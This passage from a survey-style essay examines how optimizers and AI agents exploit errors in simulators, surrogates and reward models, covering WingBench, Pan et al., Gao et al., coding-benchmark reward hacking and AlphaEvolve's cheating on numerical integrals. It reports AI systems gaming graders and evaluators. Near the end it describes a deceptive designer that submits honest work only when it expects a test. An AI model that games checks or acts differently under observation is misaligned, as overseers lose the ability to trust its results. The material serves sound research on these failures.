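An overseer can expose a checkerboard by keeping the design fixed and recomputing its stiffness with each square divided into many smaller elements. Repeating the optimization on a finer mesh is a much weaker test, because the optimizer can produce a finer checkerboard. New detail on a finer mesh doesn't prove an error either, because more and smaller holes generally do make a part stiffer for the same amount of material. In one of the survey's examples, a beam optimized with 5,400 elements has many more thin members than the same beam optimized with 600.

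### Free energy from collisions

Designs that move give an optimizer other errors to exploit. A simulator of a walking robot advances time in small steps, and many simulators treat a collision as a stiff spring that pushes overlapping bodies apart. The crudest stepping rule uses the old speed to update the position and the old force to update the speed. If the time step is h and the contact spring would make the body vibrate at angular frequency ω, this rule multiplies the combined energy of body and spring by 1 + (hω)² at every step in contact.

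Each step adds very little energy, but a contact lasts about π/(hω) steps. If hω is 0.1, the body stays in contact for 32 steps and leaves with about 37% more energy than it arrived with. After ten collisions it has more than twenty times its original energy. Halving the time step reduces the gain per collision to about 17%, but a real collision with a passive obstacle never adds energy.

Developers might never notice this error in a robot that seldom hits anything hard, because it would have little effect. But an evolutionary search that rewards speed or jumping height would favour bodies whose parts collide as often as possible.

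*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) is a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve algorithms and simulated organisms. It reports that many people in the field can describe cases where evolution exposed bugs in their code that they hadn't recognized. The collection is good evidence that searches find such bugs without anyone intending it. It can't show how often, because people contributed stories that had surprised them and nobody counted the uneventful runs. It also favours flaws that somebody recognized, since a result that looked reasonable, as checkerboards did for some years, would not have seemed worth sending in.

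### Surrogate error and solver error

A checkerboard and a collision that creates energy are both errors in the physics solver. With a learned surrogate in front of the solver, the score can be wrong in two places. Let F be the solver's result for a design and S the surrogate's estimate of it. The total error is

S − V = (S − F) + (F − V).

The difference S − F is the surrogate error, and F − V is the solver error. A study that optimizes with a surrogate and then runs the solver on the winning designs measures only the surrogate error. The surrogate and solver scores can agree on a design and both be wrong for the real part. The two errors can also have opposite signs, in which case correcting only one can make the score less accurate.

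### Wings without a score

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when searches aim for a high surrogate score and the real test is a solver that computes the airflow around the wing. Optimizers and AI agents designed aircraft wings with 38 adjustable parameters. The score was the ratio of lift to drag, averaged over three speeds somewhat below the speed of sound, and each search aimed at a low, nominal or high load. The surrogate, AeroTransformer, estimated this ratio in about a second, while the solver needed about 30 processor-core hours per wing. A search could use up to 4,096 surrogate estimates and 32 solver runs.

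Of the 6,629 solver evaluations in the two studies, 4,009 returned no score. In 2,730 of these failures, the program that builds the grid of cells around the wing either rejected the shape or stopped without a usable grid. In nearly all the others, the airflow calculation ran out of time or crashed. Such failures are rare for ordinary wings. When Yang and colleagues used the benchmark's settings to rebuild the grids for 1,000 wings that the solver had handled in the original dataset, 999 succeeded.

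Five optimizers each ran ten searches at each load. Three used the same evolutionary method, CMA-ES, but differed in what they did with the solver's results. One ignored the results and tested the 32 wings with the best surrogate scores. Another used the results to choose which wing to test next from a finished list. The third also used them to change the wings it proposed.

| Optimizer | Valid results at low load | Nominal load | High load |
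|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, surrogate score only | 0% | 26% | 37% |
| CMA-ES, results reorder a fixed list | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| CMA-ES, results change the proposals | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Differential evolution, results change the proposals | 29% | 62% | 62% |
| SMAC3, no surrogate | 36% | 28% | 15% |

Reordering the list did not help because most of the wings on it had the same problem. Using the results to change the proposals roughly tripled the share of valid results at nominal load and doubled it at high load. The methods also spread their surrogate estimates differently over the search, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

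At low load, none of the 320 wings with the best surrogate scores produced a valid result. Valid wings were not especially hard to find there, because SMAC3, which did not use surrogate scores, found one in 36% of its tests. The surrogate was steering the search towards wings that the solver could not handle. Its developers had trained it only on wings for which the solver had produced an answer, but it returns a number for any shape. Song and colleagues warn that generative surrogates for their chip coils can similarly produce smooth frequency curves that no physical coil could have.

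When the solver returned a score for the surrogate's top-rated designs, the score was high. Searches that ignored feedback ended with an average lift-to-drag ratio of about 33.2 at nominal load and 32.1 at high load, compared with 33.0 and 31.6 for CMA-ES with feedback. But the searches without feedback ended with a valid wing only four times out of ten at nominal load and five out of ten at high load, while those with feedback always did. An overseer who compared only the successful searches would conclude that ignoring the solver's results was slightly better.

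A wing that received no score may still be a good design. Yang and colleagues state that the failures reflect their own pipeline and don't show that a wing is physically impossible. When they retried 1,913 wings that had failed at the grid stage, the original script produced a valid grid for one and a finer setting did so for 605, although a valid grid doesn't guarantee that the airflow calculation will finish. Time limits caused 31% of the failures in the optimizer study, and some of those runs might have finished on a faster computer. The experiment shows that a surrogate can lead a search to designs that the solver can't check, but not how many of those designs would fly badly.

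#### Predicting the failures

A classifier that predicted which wings would fail could save many solver runs. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 wings from the original dataset. In cross-validation, the classifiers rated a failed wing as riskier than a successful one 65% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were then tested on 3,840 wings that the optimizers had proposed. At low load, where a warning would have been most useful, the three classifiers scored 41%, 50% and 52%. At nominal and high load, the scores ranged from barely above 50% to 75%.

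At least some of the loss occurs because the wings are unlike ordinary ones. When Yang and colleagues trained the classifiers on the most typical 85% of the dataset and tested them on the remaining 15%, the figures had already dropped to between 52% and 63%.

#### Higher predictions, larger errors

The AI agents in the other study all ran on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They could inspect the data, write code and run their own optimizers. Yang and colleagues describe a few of the agents' searches in detail, and for three of them they give both the surrogate's prediction and the solver's result.

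| Search | Predicted lift-to-drag ratio | Solver's result | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 18.30 | 16.04 | 14% |
| Low load | 19.08 | 15.74 | 21% |
| Nominal load | 32.76 | 32.06 | 2% |
| Nominal load | 35.70 | 33.15 | 8% |
| High load | 24.85 | 24.89 | −0.2% |

In the low-load and nominal-load searches, the wing with the higher prediction was also the more overrated one. At low load it was worse than the other wing, which is the kind of preference reversal that the theory of exploitable models describes. The same agent had begun with a wing rated at 20.64, for which the solver could not build a grid. These searches were hand-picked, and the prediction at high load was accurate, so large errors are not universal.

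The nominal-load agent noticed that the predictions were too optimistic and began subtracting a penalty proportional to a wing's distance from the nearest wing in the training data. Its next two wings both scored 33.40 in the solver, up from 33.15. The improvement is small, and Yang and colleagues point out that the agent had fitted the penalty to only two results. Another agent trained its own additional surrogate, which was about 12% too optimistic on wings that AeroTransformer predicted to within 0.5%.

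One type of agent, which worked without a prescribed routine, used all 32 solver runs. At high load, 85% of its first four tests returned a score, but only 62.5% of its first sixteen did, while its best wings kept improving. Yang and colleagues say this is what one would expect if the agent was moving into less reliable parts of the design space while keeping its good designs.

All of these numbers concern surrogate error. Nobody put the wings in a wind tunnel, so the study contains no information about solver error.

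### Cars whose gains survived the solver

The gain from optimizing with a surrogate is sometimes larger than the surrogate's error. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (Fan, Bin and colleagues, 2026) used a surrogate with an average error of 1.16% on test cars to reduce the air resistance of car bodies. A flow solver confirmed reductions of roughly 4% to 10%, several times the surrogate's average error.

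The optimizer had much less freedom than in WingBench. It could change only selected regions of the body, and only by limited amounts, so that the result remained recognizably the same car. Fan and colleagues also sent an optimum to the solver if it lay far from the training data. If the solver's result didn't match the surrogate's prediction, they simulated more cars nearby, retrained the surrogate and restarted the optimization. The confirmed gains therefore come from a procedure that corrects some of the surrogate's errors as it runs. They also give no information about solver error.

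### A power module, checked at both levels

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) offers evidence on both kinds of error. The object being designed is a power module, a stack of chips, solder, copper and ceramic that switches large currents in electric vehicles. As the module cools during manufacture, its materials shrink by different amounts, which bends the module, stresses the brittle ceramic and strains the solder. The designer chooses the ceramic material and the thickness of three layers to keep all three effects small.

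One solver run takes about three hours. Yeh ran 60 designs and used 48 to train a surrogate for each effect. The optimizers then made 20,000 surrogate evaluations per run, and Yeh checked 13 of the designs they found with the solver. The bending surrogate was accurate to within 1.1%. The ceramic stress surrogate's predictions were too low, and the errors were largest for the designs with the lowest predicted stress. Yeh added the checked designs to the training data and repeated the search twice.

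| Round | Training designs | Error in stress, compromise designs | Error in stress, lowest-stress designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −16.5% and −13.4% | −26.3% and −26.0% |
| 2 | 61 | −1.2% and +2.5% | −10.3% and −10.4% |
| 3 | 69 | not checked | −9.8% and −9.6% |

The two figures in each cell come from two different optimizers. A compromise design balances all three effects.

In the first round, the surrogate predicted a stress of about 9.6 megapascals for the supposedly best design, but the solver computed 13.0. The best of the original 60 designs had 10.6, so the new design looked better than all of them but was worse than the best one. None of the designs checked in later rounds beat the original 60 on stress either.

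Yeh concludes that the optimizers exploit surrogate error at the edges of the design space. The better evidence for this is the location of the chosen designs. Depending on the optimizer, 69% or 82% of its final designs had at least one layer within 1% of its thickness limit, where training data were scarcest. The error there also stopped shrinking after the second round, at about 10%. The size of the stress error at the chosen design, 3.4 megapascals, would not prove exploitation on its own, because ordinary selection from inaccurate scores could easily produce it. The stress surrogate was already poor on the twelve designs held back for testing, where its three worst errors were 11.8, 6.9 and 6.4 megapascals, enough on their own to imply a root-mean-square error of more than 4.

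Yeh compared the solver with published measurements of a real module. The solver underestimated the bending by 18% after soldering, 34% after the housing was attached and 15% at the end of manufacture. These errors are far larger than the surrogate's error of about half a per cent. According to the solver, the best design for low bending improved on the original 60 by 4.8%. That improvement is real if the solver is wrong by the same proportion for every design, but measurements of a single module can't show whether it is. Yeh doesn't claim that the optimized designs would perform as predicted in hardware.

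When Yeh refined the mesh for four designs, the computed bending changed by at most 0.03%, so the solver was solving its equations accurately and a finer mesh would not have revealed this problem. But the equations simplified how solder creeps and how the plastic filling hardens, and the published study left out details of the housing. Yeh adjusted the creep rate and the housing to fit the measurements from the first two stages, which reduced the errors at those stages but raised the error at the final stage from 17.5% to 25%. This is a real-product example of the difficulty Kennedy and O'Hagan's method has in distinguishing wrong parameter values from missing physics.

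Refining the mesh did change the ceramic stress, by between −16% and +15% on the same four designs, which is why Yeh calls all the stress results indicative only. Most of this change comes from how the program measures stress. It averages over the outer 0.1 millimeters of the ceramic, but the solver computes stress only at certain points, whose depth depends on the ceramic's thickness. In a ceramic 0.3 millimeters thick, extending the average from a depth of 0.09 to 0.10 millimeters includes another row of points and lowers the reported stress from 20.9 to 16.9 megapascals. An optimizer working directly on this solver could get the same reduction by choosing a thickness that brings another row of points within the 0.1-millimeter limit, while hardly changing the stress on the real ceramic.

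## Do more capable designers exploit simulators more?

One designer can be more capable than another in three ways. It can search harder, by scoring more candidates or making better use of each score. It can understand the engineering problem better, so its proposals are better even before any are scored. Or it can know more about the simulator, including where the simulator's errors are.

Search, engineering skill and knowledge of the bug have different effects in the earlier example, where a bug added 10 points to the score of one design in 100,000. A designer that relies on search alone has to score about 300,000 candidates before its best unflawed design reaches 6.5, and a pool of that size contains a flawed design 95% of the time. If a designer's average proposal is worth 3 instead of 0, the best of only 100 proposals also scores about 6.5, and the chance that any of them is flawed is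 0.1%. A designer that has no engineering skill but knows about the bug exploits it in its first proposal, which scores about 10 and has an expected true value of zero.

How a designer's knowledge affects exploitation depends on its reward. If the reward is the simulated score, a designer that knows about the bug can raise its score without improving the design, and engineering skill prevents exploitation only while improving the design is easier. If the reward depends on real tests, the designer can use the same knowledge of the simulator to avoid designs that it overrates, as the WingBench agent did when it subtracted a penalty from its surrogate's predictions.

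### Larger networks and wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to maximize a reward. The networks controlled cars on a highway, set social distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient and played the Atari game Riverraid, all in simulation. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards across these settings, each slightly different from the true reward, and trained networks of many sizes on them. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

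In these experiments, the simulated world counts as reality and the error is in the reward. The proxy reward corresponds to the simulated score S, and the true reward corresponds to V.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly. In one traffic task, the true reward was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged them. This let the many cars already on the highway drive faster, which raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp could not complete their commutes.

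Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. They are probably abrupt because training favours whichever strategy has the higher proxy reward, even by a tiny margin. Once blocking the ramp scores slightly better than merging, the network switches, and the true reward falls by the whole difference between the two strategies. An overseer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have expected this.

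They also varied capability in other ways. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy reward that penalized jerky movement too little first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and more accurate infection data lowered it slightly in the epidemic task. In these last two cases the proxy reward hardly changed, so an overseer who watched only that score would not have noticed the drop in true reward.

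Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of each network they examined. In most cases it was clearly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. A factor k estimated from such runs would also be positive, and so would predict better results from higher scores.

Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be wrong, so five out of nine does not estimate how often larger networks do harm. Whether a case counts as harm can also depend on who is judging. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but count as a failure only because the chosen true reward was the cost to a patient who can't afford much insulin.

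Riverraid provides both a counterexample and the study's only simulator exploit. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so proxy and true reward rose together. But some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, so the plane survives for a long time without shooting. Pan and colleagues do not link this bug to network size.

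### The best of *n* answers

Later the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as search alone increases. They worked with language models and reward models, which imitate human judgements. Collecting enough real judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true values. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to supply the scores. These smaller models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

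In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a question and the program keeps the one with the highest score. That answer is the champion of a pool of *n*. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of the search by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from that of ordinary answers. For the best of *n* it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the average true value of the champion, relative to an ordinary answer, follows

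R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model.

For large n, d grows roughly as √(ln n), as does the expected maximum of n normal draws. The term αd is therefore about what the base case with pure noise predicts, and −βd² is the departure from it. True value peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. If true value peaked at the best of 100 answers, the entire gain would be gone at the best of about five million.

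Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Such advance predictions are rare in work on exploitation. Since true value fell, the error can't all be the kind of noise that shrinkage corrects. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. β fell steadily as reward models got larger, so a more accurate scorer can withstand more search.

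Reinforcement learning against the same reward models gave a similar rise and fall, with R = d(α − β ln d). It needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same result. But at a given score, the two methods produced similar true values, so the score is better than the divergence for comparing search strength across methods.

In the comparison most relevant to capability, Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from the optimization. True value peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between score and true value was almost identical. A second comparison, with a much larger reward model, gave similar results.

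This is evidence against the simple claim that stronger designers exploit more. It doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, because greater size gave the models different abilities in the two studies. Pan and colleagues' larger networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones had not learned. Gao and colleagues compared two models at the same amount of search. The larger one was mainly better at writing good answers, and neither had any particular information about its reward model. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose.

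### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The earlier formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which suggests that some exploitation comes from too little capability.

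Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of data can support. In their model, true values are normal with standard deviation σ, the scorer learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one question. If the search has a divergence of at most K, the average gain in true value cannot exceed

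σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits on the gain. First, a search that moves only a distance K from ordinary answers cannot gain more than σ√(2K), even with a perfect scorer. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the gain learned from the data cannot exceed the expected maximum of that many draws. The second limit follows from Jensen's inequality, used as it was to bound the champion's score in the base case.

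For best-of-*n*, K grows like ln n, so the useful number of candidates rises in proportion to the number of comparisons. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fitted this pattern closely. A second part of the theorem is more reassuring than the curve of Gao and colleagues, because with well-chosen comparisons and a well-chosen scorer, the gain levels off as the search gets stronger instead of turning into a loss.

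On the size of the designer, newer results are less comforting than the old ones. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed judge, itself a language model. When the judge gave its verdict directly, larger models reached higher true quality. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the largest model still reached the highest peak but began to decline much earlier:

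| Parameters in the trained model | Training step at which true quality peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | near the end of the run |
| 4 billion | about 320 |
| 8 billion | about 130 |

The paper suggests that larger models may exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner, but says that these curves don't identify a mechanism. The curves also don't strictly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared models at equal divergence rather than after equal numbers of training steps. A larger model that learns everything faster would reach both its peak and its decline in fewer steps. Either way, an overseer who keeps the small model's training schedule will train the large one for too long.

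### When honest solutions are scarce

Coding tasks show the effect of the second kind of capability more clearly. An AI agent writes a program, which researchers score with visible tests, and they use hidden tests to measure whether it does what the specification requires. In *SpecBench* (2026), both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability rose, but it didn't reach zero for any model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less exploitation in larger models. The lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an improved reward.

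*EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on problems with an ambiguous specification. Companies train their models differently, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability.

The difficulty of succeeding honestly does matter. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran five recent models in text-based games, and most of them cheated more often when the task was harder. A model's capability is therefore meaningful only relative to what the overseer asks it to do. If overseers give better designers harder problems, as they normally do, the designers may cheat as much as before.

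*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives the best evidence that reward is the cause. During reinforcement learning, two small language models began to cheat, returned to honest solutions for a time, then cheated again. The researchers capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update of the model, at values from 50 down to 10. Cheating returned sooner when the cap was lower, although the model and task were the same and only the reward for honest work changed. When the researchers instead made the tasks easier, one model no longer returned to cheating, but the other, which still solved fewer of them, did.

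*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two models began cheating when the true reward stopped rising, and two others when it dropped. This resembles the designer that reaches the peak of the true value and can then raise its score only through error. A designer with better engineering knowledge reaches that point later and with a better design, but a reward based on the score still pushes it past that point.

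### Knowing the scorer

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closest to measuring the third kind of capability. It scored language models from 0 to 1 on how well they could predict what the program grading their code would accept, and compared these scores with how often the models cheated.

| Model | Ability to predict the grader | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
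| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Three base models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.48 |

Cheating became common only in models that could predict the grader. But the smallest model is worse at most things, so its low cheating rate doesn't prove that an inability to predict the grader was the cause. The last row is more informative because Llama 3 8B Instruct predicted the grader best but cheated less than the other models with similar instruction training. According to the paper, this training improved the model's knowledge of the grader but partly suppressed the use of that knowledge for cheating. A model can therefore have knowledge of a flaw without exploiting it, as the argument about rewards would suggest.

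METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were apparently trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

All of this evidence comes from software tasks, in which a designer writes text or code and a program grades it. It shows what designers do with a flawed score, but not how many flaws a simulator of wings or molecules contains or how easily a designer can find them. An agent that can read the simulator's source code or run it thousands of times has an obvious way to find these flaws.

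### Mathematical searches that cheated

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites computer programs and an evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution on most of them and beat it on several.

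They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was that the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it at a thousand points, the search can produce a function that dips below zero between them.

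The clearest case was the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, which asks for a function f that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let the system propose any function and computed the integrals numerically. The system always eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score.

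If a program estimates an integral by evaluating the function every 0.001 and treating each value as typical of the whole interval, a spike 0.0001 wide placed exactly on one of these points counts for ten times its real area. The same spike counts for nothing if it falls between two points. The stress calculation for the power module's ceramic had the same weakness, since its result depended on which row of points the average included.

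The proven ceiling made the cheating obvious at once, but engineers seldom have such a limit to check scores against. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width. This would remove the loophole, because a program can integrate such functions exactly.

They also compared an expensive language model with a much cheaper one on a related problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same quality. Fewer proposals mean fewer chances to hit a flaw by accident, so this is slight evidence that engineering skill protects against such accidents. But they don't report which model exploited the simulator more, and a more capable model may be better at writing the irregular function.

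Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve to reconstruct networks of points and lines from partial copies. For one class of networks, his first evaluator compared a fast numerical fingerprint that two different networks can share, so a search could have scored well by matching the fingerprint without reconstructing the network. When this became a realistic danger, he switched to an exact comparison, and within about an hour the search found a method that solved all 896 test cases without relying on the fingerprint. Exact checks are possible here because a mathematical definition determines what counts as correct, but no simulator of a physical object has an exact version that could replace it.

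### Programs that beat the benchmark

Other researchers use the same kind of search to improve the programs that run data centers. The evaluator scores each candidate on a fixed set of workloads. The published gains are large, and one framework, AdaEvolve, reportedly scored 12% to 60% above the best human-written programs on four tasks. In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these gains carry over to other workloads. They took 30 evolved programs, made by three search frameworks with two language models for five applications, and searched for valid workloads on which each did worse than the human-written program it had replaced.

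They found 49 distinct weaknesses:

- In 25 cases the evolved program ran much more slowly.

- In 11 it used much more memory.

- In 7 it crashed or returned an invalid result.

- In 6 its solution was worse.

One of the applications, Prism, decides which graphics processors in a cluster should run which AI models. The human program is 45 lines long and puts each model on the least loaded processor. The Engram framework evolved a 456-line replacement that tries many arrangements and repeatedly swaps models between processors. It scored higher on the benchmark, but its running time grows much faster with the size of the cluster. A shorter replacement from the OpenEvolve framework scans all the other processors every time it considers one, so in a cluster of 100 it does about a hundred times as much work for each model it places. Prism's score measured only how evenly the load was spread, so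 programs lost no points for being slow, even though a slow program can leave the cluster with an arrangement that no longer suits the demand.

The search in this case exploited an omission, similar to that of a simulator that computes a chip's speed but ignores its temperature. In the six cases of worse solutions, the problem is closer to an ordinary wrong score, because the programs relied on patterns that held in the benchmark workloads but not elsewhere.

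The results show that such workloads exist, but they don't measure how often they would arise in practice. Zhou and colleagues searched for them deliberately and didn't look for workloads on which the human programs do worst. The results also give no simple ranking by strength. Engram produced the most elaborate program for Prism, but its programs had fewer weaknesses overall than those of the other two frameworks.

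When Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for weaknesses to the score, the search selected programs without those weaknesses, and the reported gains shrank. In some cases the best robust program came close to the human original. Part of the original gain had therefore been only in the score. The AdaEvolve and Engram papers acknowledge that when an evaluator rewards only the benchmark score, a stronger search may exploit it more aggressively.

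### A designer that can reach any score

When a designer knows how to exploit the simulator, most of the designs an overseer accepts can be exploitative even if few submissions come from that designer. More search alone does not create this problem. Suppose an overseer accepts every design whose score passes a threshold, and an honest design passes 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that 1% of submissions come from a designer that can use a flaw to reach whatever score it needs. Out of 100,000 submissions, all 1,000 from this designer pass, as do 99 of the 99,000 honest ones. A design that passes is therefore exploitative with a probability of 1,000/1,099, or about 91%.

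| Share of submissions that exploit the flaw | Honest designs pass 0.1% of the time | 1% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |

The table gives the probability that a passing design is exploitative, which depends almost entirely on the ratio of the exploit rate to the honest pass rate. A rare exploit therefore matters most where honest success is also rare. Better engineering raises the honest pass rate (further right in the table). If honest designers improve until they pass 10% of the time, the 91% drops to 9%. Harder tasks lower the honest pass rate (further left), and if designers also cheat more when honest success is scarce, as the experiments above suggest, harder tasks raise the exploit rate too (further down).

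Raising the score threshold increases the proportion of passing designs that exploit the simulator. In the base case, 0.1% of honest designs score above the threshold of 4.4, and exploitative designs make up 91% of those that pass. At a threshold of 6.0, only one honest design in 100,000 passes, but the exploitative designs still do, so their share rises to 99.9%.

At the lower threshold, the honest designs that pass have an average true value of about 2.4. If the exploitative designs that pass are worth no more on average than a random design, the average true value of all passing designs is only 0.2. An overseer who applied ordinary shrinkage to scores in this range would expect about 2.4.

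In the earlier example, an overseer who knew the size of the rare bug could avoid it by choosing a design that scored 6.5. This doesn't work against a designer that can exploit the simulator to reach any score, including 6.5. If the scores it reaches this way are spread like those of the honest designs that pass, the probability of exploitation is 91% at every score above the threshold, so the overseer can't use the score to choose a safer design.

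The calculation uses only how often each kind of design passes, so it applies whether or not the designer intends to deceive. Suppose an engineer asks an optimizer for the lightest part that meets a required stiffness. If the optimizer can use checkerboards to meet the requirement, it will remove material until the computed stiffness is just enough, and the part will score the same as a good design that doesn't exploit the simulator. A language model may have learned in training that certain features raise the score, with no indication that the score is wrong. The 1% might even come from a single designer that exploits the simulator in one submission out of 100.

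A designer that meant to deceive could make its submissions depend on what the overseer checks. It could submit honest designs whenever it expected a real test, or choose a flaw that affects only properties that the tests don't measure. Gao and colleagues call such manipulation adversarial Goodhart and say that their experiments do not capture it. Without intent to deceive, exploitative designs are as likely as any others to end up in a random sample for real testing, so 300 clean tests of random submissions would be good evidence that fewer than 1% are exploitative. The same tests would be no evidence of this if a deceptive designer could tell in advance which 300 submissions the overseer was going to test.

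## Which remedies work against which kind of error?

Designers usually exploit simulator errors by accident, and engineers have developed several remedies for this. Some change the simulator, others restrict the search, and others add a few accurate checks during the search. Each remedy works only if the error has a particular form, so an overseer has to know what the remedy assumes about the error before trusting the resulting scores.

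### Averaging over many simulators

Rerunning a design with new seeds removes sampling noise, but every run still uses the same masses, friction and delays. Domain randomization varies these as well. The developer chooses a range for each uncertain physical parameter, draws many sets of values, and scores each design by its average over the resulting simulators. A design that does well only at one friction value then loses its advantage.

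Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when the number of simulators is limited. Let J(x, ξ) be the score of design x in a simulator with parameters ξ. Let J(x) be its average over all possible ξ, and Ĵₙ(x) its average over n randomly drawn simulators. The simulation optimization bias is

E[max Ĵₙ(x)] − max J(x),

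where both maxima run over all designs. It is the amount by which the best score on n simulators exceeds, on average, the best score that any design could reach across all of them.

The bias cannot be negative. For any design x, the highest score max Ĵₙ is at least Ĵₙ(x), so its expectation is at least J(x), including when x is the best design. This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. It is also the optimizer's curse again, because the designer picks whichever design happens to suit the n simulators the developer drew.

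Averaging over more simulators can reduce the expected bias but never increase it. The average over n + 1 simulators equals the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each of which leaves out a different simulator. Choosing the best design separately for each smaller set would give an average score at least as high as using one design for all of them. The expected best score on n + 1 simulators is therefore at most the expected best score on n.

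In the earlier example of a designer that climbs past the optimum, the true value falls by x²/2 at a distance x from the optimum. Suppose each simulator adds an error ax, where the slope a varies between simulators with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A search on the average score of n simulators stops where x equals their average slope, and the score there exceeds the true value by 4/n on average. Half of this excess is the simulation optimization bias, and the other half is the true value that the designer loses by missing the optimum. If every simulator also leaves out the same kind of friction, which adds 2x to every score, the average excess becomes 4 + 4/n.

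| Simulators averaged | Overstatement if the errors average zero | Overstatement if all simulators share an error of 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.04 |

The error in a single simulator is systematic, since the search can exploit it, but it varies like noise across simulators, so averaging their scores removes it. Averaging doesn't remove the error caused by physics missing from all of the simulators, however many the developer adds.

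Muratore and colleagues use this analysis to decide when a robot's controller has trained enough. They train one controller on a random set of simulators and several rivals on other sets, then measure how much each rival outperforms it on the rival's own set. If an upper bound on the average difference is too large, they start again with more simulators. With roughly the chosen probability, a controller that passes will lose no more than a permitted amount in another simulator from the same distribution. The guarantee extends to a real robot only if the robot behaves like one of those simulators.

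Muratore and colleagues tested the controllers on two real machines, one that keeps a ball at the center of a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. The researchers report that controllers trained on randomized simulators worked in most cases without further training. Both machines follow well-known equations, so much of the simulator error probably lay in parameters such as friction and delay, which randomization can cover.

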